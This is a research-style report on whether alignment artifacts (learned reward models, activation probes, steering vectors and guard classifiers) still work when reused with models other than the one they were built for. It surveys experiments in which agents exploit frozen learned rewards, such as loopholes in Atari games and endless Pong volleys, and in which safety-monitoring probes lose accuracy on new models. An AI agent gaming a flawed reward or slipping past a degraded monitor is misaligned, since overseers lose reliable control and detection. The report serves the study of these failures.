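# Reward models, probes, steering vectors and safety classifiers tested only with the model they were built for

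## What testing on the source model shows, and what reuse requires

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems to behave as their developers and users intend. Much of its practical work is building tools for one particular model, to score or steer its behaviour, read its internal state, or screen what it writes. People save these tools and reuse them, often with a different model. In this report, an *artifact* is a stored, reusable tool of this kind. Its *source model* is the model its builders made it for and first tested it with, and its *target model* is the one somebody later wants to use it with. Builders usually report how well an artifact works with its source model, but anyone reusing it needs to know how well it works with the target model.

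Four kinds of artifact matter here:

- A *reward model* is a learned function that scores behaviour; developers fit it to people's choices between pairs of behaviours and then train an AI system to score highly on it.
- A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers fit to a model's internal activity on labelled examples and then run alongside the model to detect, say, a request for help with a cyberattack.
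- A *steering vector* is a direction, often the average difference in internal activity between two contrasting sets of prompts, that researchers add to a model's internal activity as it runs in order to change what it does.
- A *guard model* is a separate classifier, these days usually a language model itself, that developers train on labelled text and use to mark prompts or responses safe or unsafe.

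### Reward models and the preference formula

In reinforcement learning, the agent or language model being trained is called a *policy*. It receives a numerical reward for what it does, and the training algorithm makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. In a board game the rules determine the reward, but nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns a reward function from people's judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model by sampling responses and rating them with the reward model. The later stages of training now also use other methods, notably reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the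 answer, but RLHF is still the main method in the stage that deals with style and preference.

The link between preferences and scores is usually the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, a reward model $r$ predicts that people will prefer the first with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

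The reward model is typically a language model with a small linear layer on the end that turns its final internal state into one number, the score. Two responses with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 88%. Adding 100 to every score leaves these predictions unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between scores. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the collected comparisons.

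For game-playing and simulated-robot agents, people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and the formula uses the sum of the rewards along each clip. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual loop, in which the current policy produces clips, a labeller compares them, the reward model updates to fit the comparisons, and the policy trains on the updated reward. The comparisons therefore cover only behaviour that this one policy produced. The data put little constraint on the score for other behaviour, which a different policy may well produce.

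### Activations, thresholds and AUROC

A language model splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of *layers*. At each layer every token has a vector of numbers, its *activation*. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out the simplest probe in their account of detecting cyberattack requests to Google's Gemini model. Take the activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ at one layer near the middle, multiply each by a learned weight vector $w$, average, add a constant $b$, and squash the result to a score between 0 and 1:

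$$s = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j + b\Big).$$

This adds almost no computation, since the model has to compute the activations anyway. *Activation steering* works in the same space. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) defines it as intervening on activations while the model runs, in the simplest case by adding a vector $v$ to each $x_j$.

$w$ and $v$ are lists of numbers, and what each number refers to depends on the source model's coordinates. If a target model's activations contain more or fewer numbers, the multiplication is undefined. Even when the lengths match, two models can use different coordinates for the same information, as *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) points out.

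To act on a score, a developer picks a *threshold* and flags every input that scores above it. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs that are flagged, and the *true-positive rate*, or recall, is the share of harmful inputs that are flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both. The classifier's *operating point* is the pair of rates at the threshold in use. For example, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports a probe for a single model, Beam-501B-A23B, that catches 93.1% of harmful passages at a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations.

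Papers more often report the *AUROC* (or AUC), the chance that the classifier scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but awkward for anyone who has to run one and needs a threshold. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) makes this criticism of AUROC in general, and the problem is worse when a classifier is reused on another model. Suppose the target model's activations raise every probe score by the same amount. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the old threshold is now too low, so false alarms increase.

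### What a test score is evidence for

Let $S(a, M, D)$ be the score of artifact $a$ when used with model $M$ on data $D$. The builder measures $S(a, M_0, D_0)$, where $M_0$ is the source model, and this score supports a claim about that combination of artifact, model and data. Reusing the artifact with another model $M_1$ on data $D_1$ requires knowing $S(a, M_1, D_1)$. The first score sets no lower bound on the second, so anyone reusing the artifact needs either a reason to think the models are alike in the relevant respect or a measurement of the second score.

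Such reasons are scarce. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what justifies extending a finding about one model's internals to another model, and concludes that the field has no clear principles for doing so. He defines a *model instance* strictly, as a particular architecture with particular starting parameters, trained on particular data. By that definition, a fine-tuned copy of $M_0$, which has had some extra training, counts as an $M_1$.

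"Generalisation" is an unhelpful word here because it covers three different changes.

Reuse can change the inputs, the model, or both. Kramár and colleagues kept Gemini the same and found that probes they had trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) changes only the model by training a probe on a base model, freezing the probe, updating the model, and running the same held-out prompts through the updated version. Any difference in AUC then comes from the model. Duan also records recall at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%, which covers the threshold problem. Most real reuse changes both the inputs and the model.

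Bakker and Louizos measured all three on one task, predicting from activations over the first 128 tokens of a worked solution whether a model will get a maths problem right. Their probes take as input each example's distances from a fixed set of reference examples, so one probe can be used on models of different sizes. They trained the probes on MATH, a set of competition problems, and used GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, as the new data.

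| Model under the probe | Test problems | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | MATH | 0.818 |
| Source model | GSM8K | 0.753 |
| New model | MATH | 0.780 |
| New model | GSM8K | 0.705 |

New data lowered the score by 0.065, a new model lowered it by 0.038, and the two together lowered it by 0.113, slightly more than their sum. A team that had tested only one of the changes would have overestimated how well the probe works under both. The new-model results are also somewhat inflated, because Bakker and Louizos first picked the source probe that transferred best among their other models. Averaged over all the source probes, the MATH score is 0.752.

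An artifact that works on other models can still fail on a different task. In *emergent misalignment*, narrow training on bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports two sets of probes on models fine-tuned in this way, one for harmful behaviour and one for the models' assessments of themselves. Both sets worked well on other models, across all 30 ordered pairs of models. Neither set worked reliably on the other's task, even within a single model.

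Keeping the inputs the same when the model changes can also be difficult. Duan's probes read activations at the end of the prompt, so the text is identical for each model. In the maths experiment, the problems are the same, but each model writes its own solution, so the probe reads activations from different text. A reward model has this problem with everything it scores, because the new policy produces all of it.

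Guard models read text rather than activations, but their results can still depend on the model they are tested with. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, two of the baselines in *UniGuard* (2026), moderate both user prompts and model replies, and the replies vary by model. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) used eight language models to answer the same 6,795 harmful queries, each with retrieved documents added, and measured how often a guard changed its verdict on a response when the query included the documents. The number of changes varied considerably with the model that wrote the response. Responses from gemma-7b-it produced the fewest changes in Llama Guard 2 and 4 but the most in a guard based on GPT-OSS-20B.

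### Reusing the artifact or reusing the recipe

Saying that a probing method "transfers" may mean either that the same weights $w$ work on a new model or that the same procedure works there. The procedure is to collect labelled activations from the new model, choose a layer, fit a new probe and validate it. Reusing this *recipe* produces a new artifact $a_1$ and a claim about $(a_1, M_1, D_1)$. It doesn't show whether the old artifact works on the new model.

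A probe can work well on the model it was built for and fail on another. When Bakker and Louizos applied their maths probes to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.53, barely better than chance. Probes they trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached about 0.785, so the information was present in the activations, but in a different direction from the one the original probes used. Duan reports a smaller loss after fine-tuning, where retrained probes recovered most of the performance that the frozen ones had lost.

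Trott's own experiment suggests why. He studied *attention heads*, the components through which a language model draws on earlier tokens, focusing on those that attend to the immediately preceding token. He used four small models from the Pythia family, each in nine versions that differed only in their random seed. These heads appeared at much the same point in training in every version, but their location in the network varied considerably more. An instruction like "find the head that does this" therefore works across versions far better than "use the first head in layer 3", and an artifact is an instruction of the second kind.

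Good results on five models, with a new probe trained for each, are good evidence that a paper's method for training probes works, but no evidence that any one of those probes would work on another model. Often the method is all anyone needs. But using it on a new model requires labelled data from that model and another round of validation, and people usually reuse a probe to avoid that work.

### How common the pattern is

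People who work on these tools describe source-only testing as the norm. McKinney and colleagues write that earlier work on reward learning "mainly focused on the performance of policies trained alongside the reward function". They knew of a few exceptions, in toy environments, Atari games and language models, mostly confined to short sections of papers. Duan similarly writes that researchers usually evaluate safety-monitoring probes on the model they developed them for. Bakker and Louizos say such monitors are "typically developed for a single model" and attribute this to each model having its own internal coordinates.

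All three statements come from the opening pages of papers that go on to test transfer, so their writers had a motive to find a gap. Two sources with less of a stake partly support them. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) calls it widely adopted practice to judge a reward model by the policies trained with it, but doesn't separate policies trained while the reward was being learned from policies trained on it afterwards. For interpretability more broadly, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that the vast majority of work has covered three model families, and lists transfer to others as an open question.

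Nobody appears to have counted how often papers on these four kinds of artifact test them on a new model. The nearest count, by Hutchinson and colleagues, concerns new data instead. They reviewed 195 papers with machine-learning evaluations from leading language and vision conferences and found that 175 used test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data and 53 used data drawn differently, with some doing both. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed 449 papers and 619 experiments on generalisation in language processing and sorted them along five axes, none of which covers changing the model underneath a fixed tool. It is fair to call testing only on the original model common, but there is no basis for giving a percentage.

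Cost is one reason rewards go untested on new policies, because each test requires training a policy. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this kind of evaluation as inherently expensive and noisy. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) avoids it for that reason and instead checks how closely the learned reward and the true one agree in ranking a large set of recorded behaviours. This check has the advantage of examining the reward across good and bad behaviour, whereas a trained policy shows only the behaviour the reward ranks highest. But it does not show how a policy trained on the reward would behave.

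### When source-only testing is enough

An artifact needs no transfer test if its owners discard it along with its source model. For rewards, McKinney and colleagues concede that someone who only wants a policy that works passably in the exact training environment can keep the agent and throw the reward away. They would call that learning a policy, with the reward as a temporary aid. Likewise, a probe needs no transfer test if it is retired with its model and the model stays the same until then. But deployed models often change. Duan lists routine changes that leave the probe in place, such as storing the weights at lower precision to save money or fine-tuning for a customer. An operator can therefore end up reusing an artifact without having decided to.

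The decision to reuse a reward model is usually deliberate. McKinney and colleagues' reason for keeping one is that someone may want to train a new policy on it, with a more powerful algorithm or a different architecture from the one that produced the comparisons.

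## Reward models learned alongside a game-playing or robot agent

Researchers can directly test whether a learned reward can train a new policy. In a *relearning test*, they freeze the reward (stop updating it), train a new policy on it from scratch, and score that policy by the true objective. Because they need to know the true objective, they run these experiments in video games and simulators, where a program computes a true score that the agent can't see. The same program usually replaces the human labeller, comparing clips by their true reward. Here, the *source agent* is the agent that trained while the reward was being learned, and the *new agent* is the one that trains on the frozen reward.

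### The training loop and its usual test

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the loop in which an agent and its reward model train together. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) first trained agents to imitate recorded human play, then used a version of this loop on nine Atari games. In each round, the agent played for 100,000 steps, and a labeller then compared random pairs of roughly 1.7-second clips from that play, with the option to mark a tie. The reward model then trained on all the labels collected so far.

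Five hundred rounds contain 50 million steps of play. The schedule with the most labels used 6,800, with 500 provided before the first round and the rest at a decreasing rate afterwards, so the labeller saw less than 1% of the agent's play.

Christiano and colleagues wanted an agent that could do a task for which nobody can write a reward function. Because the agent was their goal, its score is a fair measure of whether the training loop works, and they could score the agent as soon as the loop ended.

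It is much weaker evidence about the final reward model, because the source agent never had to learn from that model alone. The agent learned from 500 successive versions, and each update could correct behaviour that the previous version had wrongly rewarded. A new agent has only the last version to guide it from random play to good play.

In one variant of their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so it repeated the same sequence of moves in endless volleys. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, because the agent later reached situations that the labelled clips didn't cover.

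### Frozen rewards in nine Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues then ran the relearning test. For each game, they took the reward model from their best run, froze it and trained a new agent on it. The new agent did not do significantly better than the source agents in any of the nine games, even though it had a fully trained reward from its first step. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The training curves for these three games show the predicted reward rising while the game score collapses, because the agents had found loopholes in the reward.

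During the original loop, online labelling closed such loopholes. Once the agent used an exploit regularly, it appeared in the clips, the labeller marked it down, and the next version of the reward stopped rewarding it. When the reward is frozen, these corrections stop and the agent can keep using the exploit.

Ibarz and colleagues chose these three games because they are hard to explore. In Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, points are so rare that many pairs of clips contain none, and these ties teach the reward model little. The timing of rewards also matters. The learned rewards generally matched the game score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and an agent can exploit a reward that arrives slightly early or late. If the reward model gives a reward just before the agent picks up a treasure, the agent may be able to collect that reward repeatedly without ever picking up the treasure.

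Ibarz and colleagues compared predicted and true reward on the play of the agent trained alongside the reward model, and judged the Montezuma's Revenge model a success when its labels came from the game score. A new agent trained on a frozen reward model for the same game still learned to exploit it, a problem that checking the reward on the original agent's play would not have caught.

This was a small part of their paper, with only one frozen reward per game. No such collapse occurred in six of the nine games. But each reward came from the best run available, so the selection favoured the rewards.

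### A three-state example

A toy problem shows how a reward can look perfect with the agent it was learned with and fail with a new one. The problem has three states in a row, which are C, A and B from left to right. Each episode starts in A and lasts ten moves. On each move the agent goes left, goes right or stays, then receives the reward for the state it is now in.

| State | True reward | Learned reward | Labelled comparisons |
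|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | 0 | 0 | many |
| B | 1 | 1 | many |
| C | 0 | 3 | none |

Suppose the source agent starts out imitating a person who walks right, and never tries going left. The labeller sees only clips of A and B and prefers B 73% of the time, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means B should score 1 higher than A. The reward model learns this difference correctly. C appears in no comparison, so the training loss doesn't include $r(C)$, and any value of it fits the labels equally well. In a lookup table, C would keep its initial score. In a neural network, the same weights produce all three scores, so fitting A and B also changes C's score, in this case to 3.

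The source agent goes to B and stays there, which earns it 10 in true reward, the maximum, and 10 in learned reward. A new agent starts with random moves and soon tries C. The learned reward for staying is 10 in B and 30 in C, so the new agent settles in C, where its true reward is 0.

One comparison between B and C would show the error. The reward model predicts an 88% chance that the labeller prefers C, but the labeller prefers B 73% of the time. In the online loop, an agent that reached C would generate clips of it, and the labels on those clips would lower C's score.

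### More training for the source agent, worse rewards for new ones

McKinney and colleagues looked for conditions that make relearning fail more badly. Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated robot whose true reward is mostly its forward speed. They varied the source agent's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps and kept the comparisons at 2,000, spread evenly over 50 rounds of labelling. The source agent trained for 20,000 steps between rounds on the smallest budget and 160,000 on the largest. At each budget they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each, using the same learning algorithm and settings as for the source agents.

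Source agents with larger training budgets ran better, but the longer the source agent had trained, the worse the new agents did by the true reward. Choosing a training budget by the source agent's performance, the usual test, would therefore have selected the budget whose learned rewards were worst for reuse.

McKinney and colleagues think the cause is which clips the labeller saw. They compared the labelled clips from an 8-million-step run with those from a 1-million-step run. Most clips from the longer run had high true reward, while those from the shorter run ranged from poor to good. This fits the training schedule, because an agent that trains for 160,000 steps between rounds gets good quickly, and most of the later batches, at 40 comparisons each, then set one good run against another. The reward model learns to tell good running from slightly better running, but it has few labels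 on the flailing of a randomly initialised agent or on the stages between flailing and running.

The paper offers this as a hypothesis, and the experiment doesn't isolate it because changing the budget also changed the mix of clips. A direct test would add clips of poor behaviour to the 8-million-step data and check whether the new agents recovered.

### Evidence that missing data is the cause

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to that direct test because it varied which behaviour the labeller saw. In its navigation task, an agent must reach a goal in the lower left of a square and avoid a trap in the upper right. During reward learning the agent starts in the lower left, so it rarely gets near the trap. In the final test it starts in the upper right. Reward models whose labels came only from behaviour in the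 training environment detected none of the unsafe states, and the agents that used them fell into the trap 75% of the time.

In their own method, Reddy and colleagues collect labels on behaviour that no agent has produced. They first train a simulator of the environment on random play, then use it to generate four kinds of trajectory: those for which several reward networks predict different rewards, those with very high predicted reward, those with very low predicted reward, and those unlike anything labelled so far. The trajectories with high predicted reward are meant to find states like C in the toy example. With these labels, the reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap.

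Reddy and colleagues designed the navigation task so that learning from the agent's own behaviour would fail, and they also moved the starting point, so the result mainly confirms that this kind of failure can happen. Their car-racing experiment is more informative because it kept the starting conditions the same, and the reward models that learned from the agent's own driving still did worse. They attribute this mostly to clips that were too similar to each other and seldom showed the car off the road. The remedy, training on invented behaviour, requires a good enough simulator and a labeller who can make sense of that behaviour.

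### Ensembles as a partial remedy

McKinney and colleagues built a 20-by-20 grid in which a wall with a narrow gap separates an inside room from an outside room. The agent earns reward by staying in the inside room. Source agents spent most of their time there, so the labelled clips showed little of the outside room. For the relearning test, the researchers computed a near-optimal policy directly from the learned reward, so the new policy would find any spuriously high reward.

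With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than their source agents, but almost as many did much worse, with returns close to zero. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, each fitted to a different random resample of the comparisons, every new policy did at least as well as its source agent. The source agents performed about the same under both designs, so the usual test couldn't have shown which design was better.

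Averaging helps because the networks give similar scores where they have data, and their errors elsewhere are in different directions and partly cancel. Suppose five networks score state C in the toy example at 3, −2, 0.5, −1 and 1. The average is 0.3, which is below B's score of 1, so the new agent goes to B. If the errors are independent, averaging five networks divides the standard deviation of the error by $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all five share, and they may well share errors when they have the same architecture and learn from overlapping data.

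Some evidence suggests that an ensemble isn't enough. Christiano and colleagues averaged three reward networks by default, and their agents still ended up in endless Pong volleys when the labelling stopped early. Ibarz and colleagues used no ensemble in Atari, so their results don't show whether one would have helped in Hero or Private Eye. McKinney and colleagues report a benefit from an ensemble only for the two-room grid, and their HalfCheetah rewards were single networks.

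McKinney and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their environments are simple, and the HalfCheetah reward is close to a linear function of the reward model's inputs. They don't know whether their failures have the same cause as the Atari ones. The HalfCheetah trend also didn't appear in a smaller grid with one room. There, training the source agent for longer didn't harm the new policies, which did slightly better than their source agents, even though the learned reward drifted further from the true one by one distance measure. They suggest that in such a small problem, the source agent usually either finds the best policy for its reward in each round or explores so little that reward learning fails.

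### Inspecting the reward instead of training on it

Looking inside the reward model would take fewer resources than a relearning test. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) tried this in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, using reward models fitted directly to the true reward on an expert agent's play. In one small grid, the agent earns a reward for covering a goal block, but the reward model had learned to output 1 whenever no goal block was visible. When the researchers added a second goal, one block always stayed in view and the model's outputs were plainly wrong. Yet new agents trained on those outputs did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, since reaching a goal still removed one block from view.

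In the Atari game Breakout, by contrast, the network responded mostly to the position of the ball, which looks sensible. Yet a new agent trained on that reward scored 141.9, against 360.3 for an agent trained on the true reward. Inspection revealed a real flaw in a reward that worked and nothing alarming in one that did much worse. It is useful for suggesting how a reward might fail, but it can't replace the relearning test.

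### Repaired rewards and longer training

The most encouraging relearning result comes from Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), starts from a reward that a person wrote by hand and learns a correction $g$ to it:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{hand-written}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s'),$$

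where $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action and $s'$ the next state. In each round they train a policy on the current reward, then have a simulated labeller compare its behaviour with that of a fixed *reference policy*, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. The training loss discourages corrections where the hand-written reward already ranks a pair correctly. Where it ranks a pair wrongly, the loss favours lowering the score of the worse behaviour over raising the score of the better one.

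Citing McKinney and colleagues, they then trained new policies with different random seeds on the finished rewards. The new policies came close to the best achievable performance in all three simulated tasks they report: controlling autonomous cars on a highway, setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes (Glucose Monitoring).

The way PBRR collects its data is probably part of the explanation. In these three tasks, each round starts again from the reference policy's weights, rather than from the previous round's agent, and trains towards the current reward. The labeller therefore keeps seeing what a restarted policy does with that reward, which makes each round something like a small relearning test. The comparisons also always include behaviour from the reference policy. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced that policy with a randomly initialised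 one, the results hardly changed. They concluded that the range of behaviour the reference policy covers matters more than its quality, which fits the data-coverage explanation well.

If the new policies also started from the reference policy's weights, as is standard for the method on these tasks, the test was easier than McKinney and colleagues' in one respect, because a policy with random weights would begin further from the labelled behaviour. The method also used far more labels. Each round took 1,521 comparisons in Glucose Monitoring and 6,241 in the pandemic task, while McKinney and colleagues used 2,000 for a whole HalfCheetah run.

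Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained the new policies for longer than any policy had trained during the repair. Performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually deteriorated in Glucose Monitoring. During the repair, every policy had stopped after a set number of steps, so the labeller could only have seen exploits that a policy can find in that time, and longer training gives a policy time to find others. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports the same pattern across a wide range of environments and rewards, with optimisation of an imperfect reward often helping up to a critical point and then lowering true performance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. A team that plans to train for longer, or with a stronger algorithm, needs to run the relearning test under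 those conditions too.

### Whether online feedback makes frozen rewards unnecessary

One response to these failures is to avoid freezing the reward model. Christiano and colleagues concluded from the Pong volleys that human feedback generally has to continue throughout training. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen rewards and took this as support for keeping a person in the loop. The evidence in both papers supports this conclusion for Atari games.

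The reply works for someone who wants one good policy and can keep labelling for as long as it trains. This takes little work in Atari, where Ibarz and colleagues' fullest schedule amounts to about nine hours at their rate of 750 labels an hour. Exploits also have to be recognisable in a clip of a second or two, and they must not cause serious harm before a labeller sees them. When Ibarz and colleagues used human labellers, new labels arrived about every six hours, during which the agent took around 1.2 million steps. That delay is harmless in a video game but could be harmful with a physical robot.

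The labels also have to be trustworthy. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) studies a reward model that learns from an observed reward signal the agent can exploit. Continuing to update the model would teach it to reward the exploit, so in one comparison the researchers froze it after an initial phase and kept training the policy. This worked when the early data already captured the true reward, but when it didn't, as in the Absent Supervisor environment, the agent exploited the frozen reward model and its performance collapsed.

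If every new agent needs online feedback from its own labeller, each one gets a new reward model, and only the training method is reused. This doesn't help anyone who receives a finished reward model without the people who labelled its data, as is common with language models and is starting to happen in robotics. *RoboReward* (2026) observes that earlier learned rewards for robots were typically built for an individual robot setup, and offers a general-purpose model meant to work across many tasks and robot bodies. *SOLE-R1* (2026) uses a video-and-language model as the only source of reward for robots learning new tasks. Its training data include trajectories from non-experts, and its experiments check whether policies learn to exploit the reward during training.

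## Rewards inferred from expert demonstrations

Sometimes the only evidence about a task is a recording of someone doing it well. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) uses such demonstrations to look for a reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal. The main reason to recover a reward, rather than train a policy to imitate the recorded actions directly, is to reuse it. This usually means training a new policy in an environment with different *dynamics*, the rules that determine which state follows each action. For example, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a reward learned from one car in one city could train another car in another city.

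### Many rewards explain the same expert

A reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it is consistent with any expert's behaviour. Many inverse reinforcement learning methods rule this reward out by assuming that the expert acts slightly randomly and takes better actions more often. How often the expert takes each action then indicates how much better one action is than another.

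Some ambiguity remains even so. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell on *potential shaping*. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and define

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s$, $a$ and $s'$ are again the state, action and next state, and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over an episode, the agent gains each state's potential on arrival and loses it on departure. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left, the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't influence. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so $r$ and $r'$ have the same optimal policies and the demonstrations can't tell them apart.

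Shaping is harmless if the learned reward depends on $s'$, the state the agent reaches. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that the shaped and unshaped rewards then have the same optimal policies under any dynamics. But many learned rewards depend only on the state and the action, so they can include shaping only by encoding where each action leads in the training environment.

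Suppose an agent moves between a hall and a goal room, each with a red and a green button. The agent earns 1 for each step it begins in the goal room. In the training environment, red leads to the goal room and green to the hall. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the highest discounted total reward is 9 from the hall and 10 from the goal room. Let $\Phi$ of each room be its total.

| Room | Button | Leads to | True reward | Shaped reward |
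|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | red | goal room | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 |
| Hall | green | hall | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9 |
| Goal room | red | goal room | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Goal room | green | hall | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −0.9 |

The shaped reward no longer depends on the room. It is 0 for red and −0.9 for green wherever the agent is, which fits the behavior of the expert, who always presses red. If we swap the wires so that red leads to the hall, a new agent trained on the shaped reward still presses red, so it stays in the hall and earns nothing.

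This choice of $\Phi$ turns the reward into the *advantage*, which measures how far an action falls short of the best one. Fu and colleagues show that a common kind of IRL method converges to this reward, the expert's advantage, if nothing restricts the reward's form. They observe that such a reward simply encourages copying the expert.

### Adversarial imitation and forgetting

The methods in question are *adversarial*. The best known, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), repeats four steps:

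1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Train a classifier, the *discriminator* $D$, to output values near 1 for the expert's data and near 0 for the policy's.
3. Convert the output into a reward such as $-\log(1 - D(s,a))$, which is high where the policy passes for the expert.
4. Update the policy towards higher reward.

Training ends when the discriminator can no longer distinguish the expert's behaviour from the current policy's. This resembles the online loop for learning from comparisons, except that the discriminator is trained only to identify where behaviour came from, not to rate how good it is. In theory, as Fu and colleagues note, the final discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything, so the reward is the same everywhere and gives a new agent no guidance.

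In practice the final discriminator can be worse than uninformative. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, attribute this to *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while they train on new data. Early on, the discriminator learns to separate the expert from an unskilled policy. Later it sees only near-expert policies, and learning finer distinctions overwrites what it learned earlier. A new agent starts out unskilled, so the discriminator has lost what it needs to judge that agent's early behavior.

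To check this, they trained a GAIL policy on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and saved the discriminator every five rounds. They separately trained an agent on the true reward and kept its data from every stage, from random movement to good running. They then used each saved discriminator to score all of that data. Early discriminators were better than later ones at distinguishing poor behaviour from the expert's. The final discriminator gave poor behaviour a higher reward than good behaviour, so it would have pushed a new agent in the wrong direction from the start.

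To fix this, they average the rewards from all the saved discriminators, about 100 of them in a 500-round run. To keep the dynamics out of the reward, they also train the discriminator on a compressed version of the state and action from which the next state is hard to predict. An experiment on HalfCheetah suggests that the two changes address separate problems. With averaging alone, the reward could train a new agent in the original environment but failed completely when gravity changed.

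Luo and colleagues tested the full method on four simulated robots under varying gravity. They trained a new agent on each learned reward and counted how often that reward and the true reward agreed on whether an update had improved the policy. Agreement was between 91% and 94% for their method, and no rival exceeded 87% on any robot. Agreement for GAIL's final discriminator was only 26% on the four-legged "ant". A more obvious fix, training the discriminator on all the old policy data throughout, raised GAIL's agreement on three robots but lowered it from 63% to 33% on HalfCheetah.

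### Disentangled rewards

Fu and colleagues wanted a guarantee that a learned reward would transfer, which averaging doesn't provide. They call a learned reward *disentangled* with respect to a set of dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in the set. The red-button reward is not disentangled once the set includes the swapped wires.

Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), gives the discriminator a particular form:

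$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s).$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the current policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The term $h$ is meant to absorb the shaping, and the user keeps only $g$ after training. Because $g$ depends only on the state, it can't learn to reward one button more than another. In the two-room example, the ideal solution is $g = 0$ in the hall and $g = 1$ in the goal room, with $h$ equal to 9 and 10 respectively, up to constants.

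Fu and colleagues also prove a theorem for the case where the true reward depends only on the state and the training environment is *decomposable*. In that case, any state-only reward that reproduces the expert's policy equals the true reward plus a constant, so it transfers to all dynamics. Two states are linked if a single state can lead to either of them in one step, and an environment is decomposable if chains of these links connect every pair of states.

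The proof starts from the fact that the learned reward can differ from the true one only by $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s')] - f(s)$, for some function $f$ of the state. Both rewards depend only on the state, so this difference can't depend on the action. Therefore $f(s')$ must be the same whichever action the agent takes, which means that linked states have the same value of $f$ and that $f$ is constant in a decomposable environment.

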